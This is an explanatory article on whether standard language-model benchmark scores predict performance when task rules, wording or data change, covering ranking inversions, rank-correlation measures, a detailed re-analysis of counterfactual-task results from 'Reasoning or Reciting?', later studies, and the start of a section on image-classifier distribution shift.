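# Do standard benchmark scores predict performance when task conditions change?

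## Default scores, counterfactual scores and model rankings

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. Developers and outside testers run many models on the same set, and a leaderboard ranks the models by score. Buyers use these leaderboards. A company can choose among hundreds of models, and MIT News reported in February 2026 that companies often narrow the choice with platforms that rank models by user feedback. Anyone who picks the top model in a ranking assumes that it will also do best on their own work, where the wording, the numbers and sometimes the rules are different.

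Researchers can test whether standard benchmark scores predict performance under changed conditions by scoring the same models on the usual version of a task and on an altered version. The usual version, called the default condition, uses the rules, wording and problems that dominate training text and published benchmarks. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output y under a "world" w, the set of conditions under which the problem is solved. For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. The default world is the one that most examples of the task in text assume, so for addition it is base 10.

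### Four kinds of alteration

Any altered version of a benchmark is a perturbed benchmark, but alterations differ in how much of the task they leave alone.

Rewording changes only the prompt. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable criterion: the correct answer must stay the same, and the prompt must keep all the information the solver needs. Typos, extra spaces and paraphrases can all meet it. Rewording can raise a score as well as lower it. In *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in instructions lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

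A tester can also write new problems of the same kind, which changes x and keeps f and w. Testers usually do this because of contamination, which means that benchmark problems, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out, and its default score then overstates how well it would do on new problems. Developers train on different text, so the overstatement probably differs from model to model. The US standards agency NIST has tried to prevent contamination with an evaluation programme that keeps its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data* (2026).

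Problems with changed numbers or a changed solution method are closer to the original. For example, five people can sit in a row in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, and the same method gives 5,040 for seven people. If the seven sit at a round table instead, and rotations count as the same seating, the text hardly changes, but the solver must also divide by seven to get 720. A model that has learned a template for the row problem would still get the right answer for seven people in a row, but not for seven at a round table.

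Wu and colleagues call a task counterfactual when it changes a rule or assumption of the default task but the same general procedure still solves it. For example, adding by columns and carrying works in both base 10 and base 9. The sum 45 + 36 is 81 in base 10 and 82 in base 9. In base 9, the units column adds up to eleven, which is one nine and two, so the solver writes 2 and carries 1, and the next column adds up to 8. Wu and colleagues built eleven tasks on this principle. They chose rules that were less common than the default but not necessarily new to the models, since many textbooks cover base-9 addition.

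### When two models change places

It is easy to confuse three questions about default and counterfactual scores: whether scores fall, whether some models' scores fall further than others', and whether the order of the models changes. The first two can be answered from each model's drop, which is its default score minus its score under the altered condition. The third requires comparing the models with each other under both conditions, because a ranking inversion occurs only when two models change order.

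In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues found that various rewordings lowered average performance by up to about 21%. The average worst-case loss was 2.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 11.5% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A single perturbation changed the models' relative ranking in 63% of cases, a figure that can't be worked out from the drop in average performance.

The condition for an inversion is a line of algebra. Suppose that A scores a and B scores b by default, with A ahead, and that their drops are d(A) and d(B). After the change A has a − d(A) and B has b − d(B). A now trails exactly when a − d(A) < b − d(B), which rearranges to

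d(A) − d(B) > a − b.

So A falls behind B when A's drop exceeds B's by more than A's lead in default score. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) states the same condition for a different change, switching from one group of human annotators to another.

Two models swap places only if the higher-scoring model's drop exceeds the other's by more than its original lead. If every model loses 40 points, the order stays the same. Such a drop is also hard to interpret by itself, since the altered version may simply be harder, and Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Unequal drops do not necessarily change the order either. If every model keeps four fifths of its score, a model on 90 loses 18 points and a model on 60 loses 12, but the first still leads by 72 to 48. In general, if every model keeps a fraction k of its score, the drop of a leading model A exceeds that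 of model B by (1 − k) times A's lead, which is less than the whole lead unless k is zero. The strongest model on a leaderboard can therefore have the largest drop in points and keep its rank.

The following scores are invented, for five models:

| Model | Default score | Altered score | Drop | Default rank | Altered rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 72 | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 85 | 75 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
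| C | 80 | 68 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 60 | 45 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Every model falls, by 13 points on average. A's drop exceeds B's by 8 points, A's lead was only 5, and B overtakes it. A's drop also exceeds C's, by 6, but A led C by 10 and stays ahead. E has the second-largest drop in the table and changes places with nobody, because it was already last. (With real scores a tester would also have to ask whether a 3-point reversal could be chance, which calls for a significance test.)

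### Three measures of agreement

Pearson's r is calculated from the scores themselves. For each model, the difference between its default score and the average default score (77) is multiplied by the difference between its altered score and the average altered score (64). These products add up to 555. Dividing 555 by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, 580 and 578, gives an r of about 0.96. Subtracting the same amount from every score, or shrinking all scores in proportion, does not change r, so r can be high even if performance collapses. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes that models affect r to different extents depending on the size of their scores. In the table, model E alone contributes 323 of the 555.

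Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on the models' ranks instead of their scores. Tied models each get the average of the ranks they share (*EvalBuilder*, 2026). Without ties, rho equals 1 − 6S/[n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of models and S is the sum of their squared changes in rank. Here A and B each move by one rank, so S is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Kendall's tau counts pairs. Five models make ten pairs. Nine keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Mizrahi and colleagues use the version that allows for ties,

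tau = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)),

where P is the number of pairs in the same order, Q the number in reversed order, and T and U the numbers of ties in one ranking and in the other. Both rho and tau run from 1 for the same order to −1 for a reversed one. Tau has the plainer reading. If there are no ties, (1 − tau)/2 is the share of pairs that changed order, so a tau of 0.8 means one pair in ten.

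All three correlations are high, even though the top model has changed. Rho and tau would have been the same if D and E had changed places instead of A and B, because neither measure depends on where in the order a swap happens. Neither gives special weight to the top of the list, which is the only part that matters to someone who wants the best model. The usual thresholds do not solve this problem. *Benchmark^2* (2026) counts an average tau above 0.7 between benchmarks as high consistency, and the invented table would pass. Different measures also need different thresholds. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of benchmarks and found that Pearson's r was consistently about 0.2 higher than tau.

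The same thing happens on real leaderboards. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) re-ranked 4,576 models from Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard after removing one of the six benchmarks in its overall score. The old and new rankings agreed with a tau of 0.946, but the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 ranks. Ties aside, a tau of 0.946 over that many models means that about 280,000 pairs switched order.

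### What each point in a correlation stands for

A reported correlation between default and altered scores is incomplete unless we know what each data point represents. In the table, each point is a model and the task is fixed, so the correlation is across models. This is the relevant correlation for choosing between models.

Researchers can also hold the model fixed and vary the difficulty of the task. Wu and colleagues measured how accurately GPT-4, an OpenAI model, added two-, three- and four-digit numbers in base 10 (the default) and in other bases (the counterfactuals). Default and counterfactual accuracy were correlated. Such a correlation is evidence that what makes a problem hard by default also makes it hard under the changed rule, and perhaps that the model uses some of the same method for both. Because the test involves only one model, it doesn't show whether another model would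 do better.

Default scores can closely track altered scores within each model without predicting which model will score higher after the change. In another invented example, model F scores 95, 80 and 60 on easy, medium and hard problems by default, and 60, 40 and 20 after a change of rules. Model G scores 90, 70 and 50, then 70, 55 and 35. The correlation between default and altered scores is above 0.99 within each model, yet F scores higher than G at every level by default and lower at every level after the change.

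The pooled correlation combines the scores of several models on several datasets in one calculation. For F and G, it is 0.77 across the six pairs of scores, even though the two models swap order on every dataset. It is high because models score well on easy problems and poorly on hard ones in both conditions. When there are many datasets of very different difficulty, this effect can outweigh any difference between models. The pooled correlation is useful for roughly predicting a model's score on an altered dataset. To choose between models, the tester should compute the correlation separately on each dataset.

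### How the spread of models changes the correlation

The correlation between default and counterfactual scores depends heavily on which models are included. Two models swap ranks only when the higher-scoring model drops further than the other by more than its default lead. Quite uneven drops may therefore not change the ranking if the models' default scores are far apart, while small differences in drops can change it if the scores are close.

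If drops are unrelated to default scores, Pearson's r between default and counterfactual scores is S/√(S² + s²), where S is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of default scores and s is that of drops. With s at 5 points, r is 0.95 among models of very mixed quality, where S is 15 points, but 0.51 among close competitors, where S is 3 points, even though the drops vary equally in both cases. Rank correlations generally move in the same direction. In the earlier table, keeping only A, B and C and ranking them again lowers rho from 0.9 to 0.5 and tau from 0.8 to 0.33.

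Perlitz and colleagues measured this on more than 40 real benchmarks. Sets of models with neighbouring ranks had lower tau than sets of the same size drawn at random from the whole range, and the difference grew as the sets got smaller. They also report that the top three models almost never rank in the same order on different benchmarks. Tau also varied widely across small sets. Between two chat benchmarks, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, it ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models included, and they recommend using at least ten models.

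Much of the variation in scores across a large collection of models comes from model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that, within a single benchmark, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once the scores predicted from parameter count were subtracted. Even the sign of a correlation can depend on which models are included. Across all 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.5 between MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, but in a subset of 188 better-known models it was −0.64. They attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes in the two groups. Size cannot explain all of it, because the negative correlation within the subset barely changed when they controlled for parameter count.

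The high correlation across a wide range of models is still correct, and the default ranking is probably a good guide for someone deciding whether to replace a very small model with a very large one. For someone choosing between the top two, the correlation among close competitors is more relevant, or they can simply compare the two models directly.

The number of models also affects how likely a ranking is to change. Jha found identical rankings of six models, a tau of 1.00, whether experts or crowdworkers judged the answers. But changing the judges shifted the models' win rates unevenly, and the difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Two models with adjacent ranks were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places, although they did not. Jha then spread more models evenly over the same range of win rates and calculated the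 chance that at least one would change rank. It was 28% for six models, 86% for ten and 99.97% for twenty. A long leaderboard can therefore keep a high tau even when at least two of its models will almost certainly swap places. The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent and roughly normally distributed, and six models are too few to confirm this. But adding models to the same range still makes a change more likely, because it narrows the gaps between them.

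*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effects of changes in a company. In its small dataset, the benchmark ranking of 12 models agreed closely with their ranking on real changes (rho = 0.92), and the same five models led both lists. But the model ranked second on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes, where the models ranked fourth to eighth scored within 0.2 of one another.

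## Eleven tasks with their usual rules changed

Wu and colleagues scored four language models on eleven tasks, each under its usual rules and again under changed ones. They mainly wanted to know whether the models reason or recite, but their results also allow a comparison of rankings. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude v1.3 from Anthropic and PaLM-2 from Google, all in versions of early 2023. (Google had not opened the largest PaLM-2 to the public, so they tested the second-largest.)

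Three of the tasks were adding numbers in unusual bases, running Python programs in a dialect with changed indexing, and writing programs in that dialect. Two others were finding a sentence's main subject and verb in an English with a different word order, and drawing conclusions from premises that contradict common sense. Four more were locating objects in a room with altered compass directions, writing code to draw objects upside down or sideways, giving chord fingerings for retuned guitars and ukuleles, and recalling notes of famous melodies in unfamiliar keys. The last two were judging whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped squares, and completing a triple in the card game SET with one rule inverted.

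Each main prompt stated the rules and gave no worked examples. For every task except program writing, the researchers also tested a version that added "Let's think step by step". This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, usually makes a model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

Both versions of a task use the same procedure, so a model that has learned the procedure should do about equally well on both. If the model instead relies on patterns specific to the default rules, it should do worse after the change. This reasoning fails if the counterfactual version is inherently harder or if the model failed to understand the new rule.

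### Checking that a model understood the new rule

If a model ignores an instruction to add in base 9 and adds in base 10 instead, we can't judge its skill in base 9 from its wrong answers. Wu and colleagues therefore gave each task a counterfactual comprehension check, a much simpler question that describes the new rule in the same words as the task and has a different answer under the old rule. For chess, the model has to name the squares where the knights and bishops start. For the Python dialect, it has to give the output of very short commands, such as one that picks a letter out of a word.

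In the check for addition, the researchers gave the models 200 numbers in each base and asked for the next number. Half ended in the base's highest digit, where adding one requires a carry, and the rest ended in 0, where it does not. GPT-4 got between 90% and 100% right in the four unusual bases. In base 9, Claude got 47.5% right and PaLM-2 53.5%. That is about what we'd expect from a model that kept counting in base 10, which would get only the numbers ending in 0 right and score 50%.

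The comprehension check makes GPT-4's results easier to interpret than those of the other models. When GPT-4 passes the check but fails the task, it has understood the rule and cannot apply it well. When Claude fails both, it may have misunderstood the rule or been unable to apply it, as Wu and colleagues concede. The check also doesn't test understanding alone, because the questions about the Python dialect require the model to run a small program. The distinction matters less to someone choosing a model, since a model that misunderstands a new rule will also do badly on the job.

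### Addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16

For each base, Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 random two-digit sums. In the unusual bases they kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that ignored the instruction would score zero. These are the accuracies in per cent with step-by-step prompting:

| Model | Base 10 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
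| GPT-3.5 | 99.0 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| Claude | 98.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4 | 98.2 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

On two-digit addition, GPT-4 ranks third in base 10, behind GPT-3.5 and Claude, but first in every other base. These are ranking inversions, but the base-10 ranking was based on very small differences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are eight sums in a thousand apart in base 10 and 29 percentage points apart in base 9. The base-10 task was too easy to distinguish the three best models, and a test on which every model scores 98% or 99% cannot predict which will do well on anything else. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 100% in base 10, but in base 8 GPT-4 scored 82.3% and GPT-3.5 scored 8.3%.

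The size of the drop also depends on how many worked examples the prompt includes. GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% with no examples to 67.0% with two and 88.4% with sixteen. In base 8 it reached 99.9%, the same as in base 10. Gaps of 11 to 13 points remained in the other bases, and the gains were levelling off, so Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would close them. They ran this experiment only on GPT-4, so we don't know whether examples would have helped Claude or GPT-3.5 more and changed how the models ranked.

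### Python with counting from one

Python numbers the items in a list from 0. Wu and colleagues invented a dialect called ThonPy that numbers them from 1 and is otherwise identical. Item 4 of the word "qrstu" is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. Real languages such as MATLAB and R also count from 1.

The programs came from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. In the execution task, models had to give a program's output for a given input. The researchers scored only the 113 test cases whose output depends on the counting convention. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 fell from 73.5% to 24.8% under the new convention, GPT-3.5 from 54.0% to 10.6%, and Claude from 36.3% to 6.2%. PaLM-2 could not produce long enough answers to be included. The three models ranked the same under both conventions, but GPT-3.5 and Claude passed only 26% and 37% of the comprehension checks, against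 91% for GPT-4, so their low scores may mostly reflect a failure to adopt the new convention.

In the generation task, each model wrote the program itself. This table shows how often a single attempt passed all the tests, on the 53 problems where running the standard solution in ThonPy gives wrong results:

| Model | Python (%) | ThonPy (%) | Drop | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 | 49% |
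| GPT-3.5 | 68.9 | 25.1 | 43.8 | 36% |
| Claude | 47.6 | 15.7 | 31.9 | 33% |
| PaLM-2 | 29.2 | 7.4 | 21.8 | 25% |

All four models lost at least half of their score at programming, and their ranking did not change. The two strongest models lost the most points, but models with higher default scores kept a larger share of their score. PaLM-2 scored lowest in both conditions and had the smallest drop because it had few points to lose, so the drops alone are a misleading measure of robustness.

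HumanEval was a good predictor here partly because it separated these four models so clearly, with 14 to 21 points between neighbours by default.

### Compass directions on changed axes

Wu and colleagues report a reversal only in the spatial task. They described 100 rooms, each with three objects on three different sides, and asked for the objects' coordinates. An answer counted as correct only if all three objects were in the right relative positions, which would happen by chance about 17% of the time.

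As the default they placed north at (0, −1), so that the vertical coordinate increases downwards. This looks odd to anyone who learned graphs at school, but most image-processing software uses it, and the researchers believed that models had met it most often in training. They then changed the axes in six ways. Two versions swapped a pair of opposite directions, three rotated all directions, and one permuted them at random. Accuracies in per cent with step-by-step prompting were:

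| Model | Default | North–south swap | East–west swap | Turn of 90° | Turn of 180° | Turn of 270° | Random | Mean of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98 | 71 | 23 | 24 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 25.5 |
| Claude | 85 | 50 | 71 | 30 | 49 | 11 | 39 | 41.7 |
| PaLM-2 | 84 | 95 | 80 | 38 | 91 | 38 | 54 | 66.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82 | 66 | 36 | 27 | 29 | 22 | 22 | 33.7 |

Wu and colleagues describe the reversal in terms of drops in accuracy. GPT-4 has the best default accuracy but the largest drop, while PaLM-2 does worse by default but is the most robust. The accuracies in their appendix show that the ranking changes too, which a larger drop alone would not guarantee. On the average of the six versions, GPT-4 goes from first place to last and PaLM-2 goes from third to first. GPT-4 led PaLM-2 by 14 points by default, but its drop was 54.5 points larger, more than enough to reverse their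 order. PaLM-2 beats GPT-4 in each of the six versions. GPT-4 also comes last if we average only the three rotations, or if we count correctly placed objects instead of complete rooms.

Misunderstanding the new directions doesn't explain GPT-4's drop in score. In the comprehension check, GPT-4 stated the new coordinates of all four directions correctly in every version, but then failed to use them to place the objects. It scored below chance on three of the six versions, as a model would if it kept reverting to the usual directions. For the 270° turn, PaLM-2 passed only 59% of the checks but still placed more objects correctly than GPT-4.

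The reversal is less general than it looks, partly because it depends on the prompt. Without the instruction to think step by step, PaLM-2 had the highest default accuracy (90%) and GPT-4 the lowest (79%), and PaLM-2 also led on the changed axes, with a mean of 70% against 30% for GPT-4. Adding the instruction raised GPT-4's default score by 19 points and lowered its mean on the changed axes by about 5, which put it first in the default ranking and last in the changed one.

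The other is the choice of default. The north–south swap gives the ordinary school graph, with north pointing up, which several plotting libraries also use. PaLM-2 did better on this version (95%) than on the official default (84%), perhaps because it had seen this version more often in training. If we treat the upward axis as the default, PaLM-2 leads both before and after the change, but GPT-4 still falls from second place to last.

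Wu and colleagues say an obvious explanation is that the models were trained on different data, so each may be familiar with different conventions. They also mention an explanation from research on inverse scaling, that larger models do worse on some tasks because they rely more on patterns memorized from their training text. They don't test either explanation, and doing so would be hard because none of the three companies disclosed its training data.

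### What the published correlations measure

Apart from this reversal, Wu and colleagues report a strong correlation between default and counterfactual performance. They show it in four plots, all of GPT-4 with step-by-step prompting. Each plot compares accuracy in the two conditions across easier and harder parts of a task. They don't report correlation coefficients, but their appendix contains the numbers needed to calculate Pearson's r.

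For addition, the parts are sums with two, three and four digits. GPT-4's accuracy on these was 98.2%, 87.1% and 83.4% in base 10, and 38.6%, 32.2% and 14.6% in base 9. The correlation with base 10 is 0.86 for base 9, and it ranges from 0.75 for base 8 to above 0.99 for bases 11 and 16. Each correlation is calculated from three points. SET also has three points, because the researchers asked GPT-4 to find one, two or all three cards of a triple. Accuracy was 100%, 24% and 15% under the normal rules and 61%, 6% and 3% under the inverted rule, a correlation above 0.99.

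The other two plots have more points and weaker correlations. Across ten types of guitar chord, r is 0.88 between accuracy on a normally tuned guitar and average accuracy on the retuned ones. Across the positions of the first seven notes in melodies, r is 0.67. Much of that correlation comes from the first note, where GPT-4 was most accurate in every key. Without it, r is 0.25. The default scores for melodies are also coarse, since the test used eight songs and each song changes the score by 12.5 percentage points.

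Wu and colleagues infer from these correlations that GPT-4 has some skill that carries over between the two conditions, so reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also see a sign of memorization in the addition results, because accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers got longer. Memorization would produce this pattern, but a model that had not memorized the answers could show it too. If a model gets each column of a sum right with the same probability, independently of the others, its accuracy on four-digit sums will be the square of its accuracy on two-digit sums. In base 9, this rule predicts that GPT-4's accuracy will fall from 38.6% to 14.9%, close to the 14.6% it scored. In base 10, the rule predicts a fall from 98.2% to only 96.4%, because there are few errors to compound. GPT-4 did worse than the rule predicts in base 10 and in the remaining bases,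 so the rule is not a full account, but it shows that accuracy can decline slowly from a high starting point without memorization.

None of the four plots compares one model with another. Wu and colleagues make that comparison using their main bar charts, and observe that on most tasks the models that do better under default conditions also do better under counterfactual conditions. They give no correlation coefficient for this claim, which is the one that matters for choosing between models.

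### The order of the four models, task by task

The paper does not report the Kendall's tau values below, which were calculated for each task from the accuracies in its appendix. For tasks with several counterfactual versions, the calculation uses each model's average over them. For program writing it uses the 53 problems described above, and for drawing it uses the human ratings.

| Task | Models | tau, plain prompt | tau, step-by-step prompt |
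|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 4 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Running programs | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Writing programs | 4 | 1 | not tested |
| Subject and verb | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Logic | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Locating objects | 4 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Drawing | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Guitar chords | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ukulele chords | 4 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Melodies | 4 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Chess openings | 4 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| SET | 4 | 0 | 1 |

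The table broadly supports what Wu and colleagues say about most tasks. With step-by-step prompting, its rows contain 58 pairs of models with no tie in either condition. Of these, 47 keep the same order in both conditions and 11 (19%) swap.

GPT-4 accounts for much of the agreement. With the step-by-step prompt, it outscored the other model under both the default and the changed rules in all 25 of its comparisons outside addition and locating objects. Its default lead was usually large. In SET, for example, it scored 100% and the runner-up scored 64%. Among the other three models, 6 of the 27 untied pairs changed order. The default scores were therefore a very good guide to the best model on most tasks, and a somewhat less reliable guide to the order of the rest.

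A single value of tau means little with so few models. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the default order and a 1 in 6 chance of giving a tau of at least 0.67. With three models, the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 6. The rows also aren't independent, because the same four models appear in nearly all of them and a generally strong model will tend to come first in every row. Twelve rows are therefore much weaker evidence than twelve separate sets of models would be.

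Some of the disagreement between the rankings before and after the change also means little. In chess, half of the openings were legal, so guessing earns 50%. Under the default rules, GPT-4 scored 87.8% with step-by-step prompting. With the knights and bishops swapped, all four models scored between 48.9% and 53.6%, and with 400 openings, none was clearly better than guessing. Their order after the change is probably luck, which would explain why the default scores didn't predict it.

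The prompt also changes the result. When the models reason step by step, tau rises from 0 to 1 in SET and falls from 0.33 to −0.33 for locating objects. How well a default score predicts the counterfactual order therefore depends on both the task and the prompt.

Claude was better at finding subjects and verbs in the altered word orders than in normal English, scoring 60.0% against 55.0% with the plain prompt and 60.4% against 51.0% with the other. With the plain prompt, this put it ahead of GPT-3.5, which had led it by 17 points in normal English. Wu and colleagues' description of counterfactual performance as consistently lower is true of GPT-4 throughout, but not of every model on every task.

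"Reasoning or Reciting?" concludes from the correlations that default performance can be a good indicator of counterfactual performance and that "we should not discount the utility of traditional evaluations". A footnote adds that the correlations are not necessarily causal. If a general skill produces both scores, a model with more of that skill will do better in both conditions. But a developer can raise the default score by training on more base-10 sums or more problems like those in HumanEval, and this might not improve scores in base 9 or ThonPy. The more developers do this, the less reliably the old correlation would predict how new models perform in the counterfactual conditions.

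### Whether the changed tasks are simply harder

Wu and colleagues raise the objection that base-9 addition might be harder than base-10 addition for any solver, whatever it has memorized. In base 11 the solver has one more digit to handle, and in base 9 sums are slightly longer on average. The melody task has a similar problem. A musician asked for the fifth note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key may first recall the note in the familiar key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one.

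Their reply is that a solver could avoid the longer route by storing the melody as a series of intervals and applying them directly, which would be equally easy in any key. The prompt lets the model choose its method, so a model that has to go through the familiar key may already be showing the dependence that the test is meant to detect. This reply works for melodies but is weaker for addition, because every method of adding in base 11 has to handle the extra digit.

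Another difference is that the selection of sums makes the base-9 set harder. A sum has different answers in base 9 and base 10 only if at least one column adds up to nine or more, so every base-9 problem in the test requires a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 require none. This can't account for much of GPT-4's drop. GPT-4 got only 1.8% of the base-10 sums wrong, so even if all its errors were on sums with a carry, it still solved more than 97% of those.

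The pattern across bases is better evidence against the objection. Base 16 needs six extra digits and base 11 only one, yet GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and 56.5% in base 11. It also did better in base 8 than in base 9, which is closer to base 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16 but rarely 9 or 11, and Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each base occurs in training text. Difficulty still seems to matter, since GPT-4's advantage in base 16 nearly disappears on four-digit sums, where it scored 9.1% in base 16 and 8.9% in base 11.

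Changed tasks can also be easier than they appear. In the logic task, the researchers replaced words to make the premises false, such as by turning a statement about dogs into one about headphones. A model could reverse the replacement and solve the familiar problem. Wu and colleagues think this may explain the high scores on that task. It might also help explain why the ranking held perfectly there, because a model that converts the new problem back to the old one is using the skill that the default version measures. Such a simple conversion doesn't work for ThonPy, because subtracting one from every index fails for Python's dictionaries, where the number in brackets is a label and not a position.

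Unequal difficulty is less of a problem for ranking models than for interpreting drops in scores. It changes the ranking only if it affects some models more than others, which a buyer would want to know. But if a task becomes so hard that all scores are near zero or chance, as in chess, the ranking becomes noise.

### Later tests with changed rules

Some newer models no longer do worse in unfamiliar number bases, at least on easy material. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four OpenAI models on ten number puzzles from languages whose counting systems use bases such as 5, 6, 8, 20 and 24. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every puzzle in both conditions of the experiment, with five runs per puzzle. Neither showed the drop that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-4, but the test cannot rank the two models because both scored perfectly.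 Ten puzzles is also a small sample, and solving them is a different task from adding thousands of two-digit numbers.

Smaller models can still lose a large part of their score when a rule contradicts what they have learned. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. On problems with contrary-to-fact rules, the larger model fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller one from 64.2% to 36.0%. The larger model lost more points but still scored higher. Each kept about 55% of its score, which is close to the case where all models keep the same share and their ranking cannot change. However, this is only one pair of models, and their sizes already suggested which would be stronger.

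*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on eleven datasets, one of which was Wu and colleagues' addition problems. The paper splits counterfactual reasoning into four steps: identifying the relevant variables, drawing a graph of how they affect one another, spotting what the question changes, and working out the result. On the first step, GPT-5 identified the variable that a counterfactual question alters with an F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly named variables, of 88.2 out of 100 on the addition data and 69.3 on a program-execution dataset with a changed coding rule. This step is more like the comprehension check than the addition test. The scores don't show whether the drop in accuracy has shrunk, because a model can name the number base correctly and still add wrongly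 in it, as GPT-4 did in 2023.

Using longer numbers solves the ceiling problem in two-digit addition. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested eight reasoning models on addition and multiplication in base 7 and base 10, with numbers of one to ten digits. There were 50 problems for each combination of base, operation and length, and each model made 32 attempts at every problem. This design is well suited to comparing rankings because it tests the same models on the same operations in a usual and an unusual base, over a wide range of difficulty. The study focused mainly on repeated attempts, and found that models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once in many attempts. So even within one base, a ranking by first attempts may not match a ranking by the best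 of 32, and a tester comparing the two bases has to use the same number of attempts in each.

The word "counterfactual" also describes a different kind of test. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open-ended questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. These questions change an event rather than the rules of a task. They have no single correct answer, so an automatic judge gives each response two scores. For the first, it breaks the response into causal claims and checks whether the response supports the links between them. For the second, it marks the response against criteria written for that question. The final score is the average of the two. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, with 64.6 out of 100, and GLM-5.1 scored lowest, with 52.0.

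WhatIfBench has no matched default versions of its questions. A matched version might ask how smartphones actually changed society, under the same marking scheme. Without one, nobody can calculate a drop in score. GPT-5.5 may have lost 35 points because of the imaginary premise, or because it is hard to write any long causal explanation that satisfies a strict judge. The benchmark therefore can't be used to tell whether default scores predict counterfactual ones.

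Wang and colleagues compare WhatIfBench's ranking of six models with an outside measure of general ability, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The two rankings have a rho of 0.94 and no ties, so they differ only in the order of two adjacent models. Two older benchmarks of counterfactual questions agreed much less with the index, with a rho of 0.37 for CounterBench and 0.09 for IfQA. All six models scored between 89.7% and 93.0% on IfQA, so small differences could easily change their order. CounterBench scores were more spread out, from 76.7% to 85.7%. The CounterBench ranking has a rho of only 0.2 with WhatIfBench's, calculated from the ranks Wang and colleagues report. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on CounterBench and fourth on WhatIfBench.

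## Image classifiers on shifted test data

The largest body of evidence on whether standard test scores predict scores under changed conditions comes from image classification, in which a program must pick the right label for a picture. Studies of image classifiers have compared hundreds or even thousands of models, whereas Wu and colleagues compared four language models. Most of the image studies date from 2019 to 2024 and the classifiers are now old, but much of the theory about when models keep their ranking on different data comes from this work.

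In most of this research, the task stays the same and only the images change. They may come from another camera, another hospital or a later year. Researchers call this a distribution shift. They call the default score, measured on unseen images from the same source as the training data, "in-distribution" accuracy, and the altered score, measured on the changed images, "out-of-distribution" accuracy.

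### Two rebuilt test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) investigated whether scores on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, had become misleading after researchers spent almost a decade tuning competing models against the same test pictures. Such tuning can raise a model's score without making it any better at recognising new pictures, a problem known as adaptive overfitting.

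They built a new test set for each benchmark by repeating the original steps. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 pictures from the same larger collection as the original, and two of the authors did the labelling that paid students had once done. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 pictures from the photo site Flickr, all uploaded in a similar period to the originals. They then hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to select the pictures that showed a given class, as the makers of ImageNet had done. (GSM1k, a later set of school maths problems, copied this design.)

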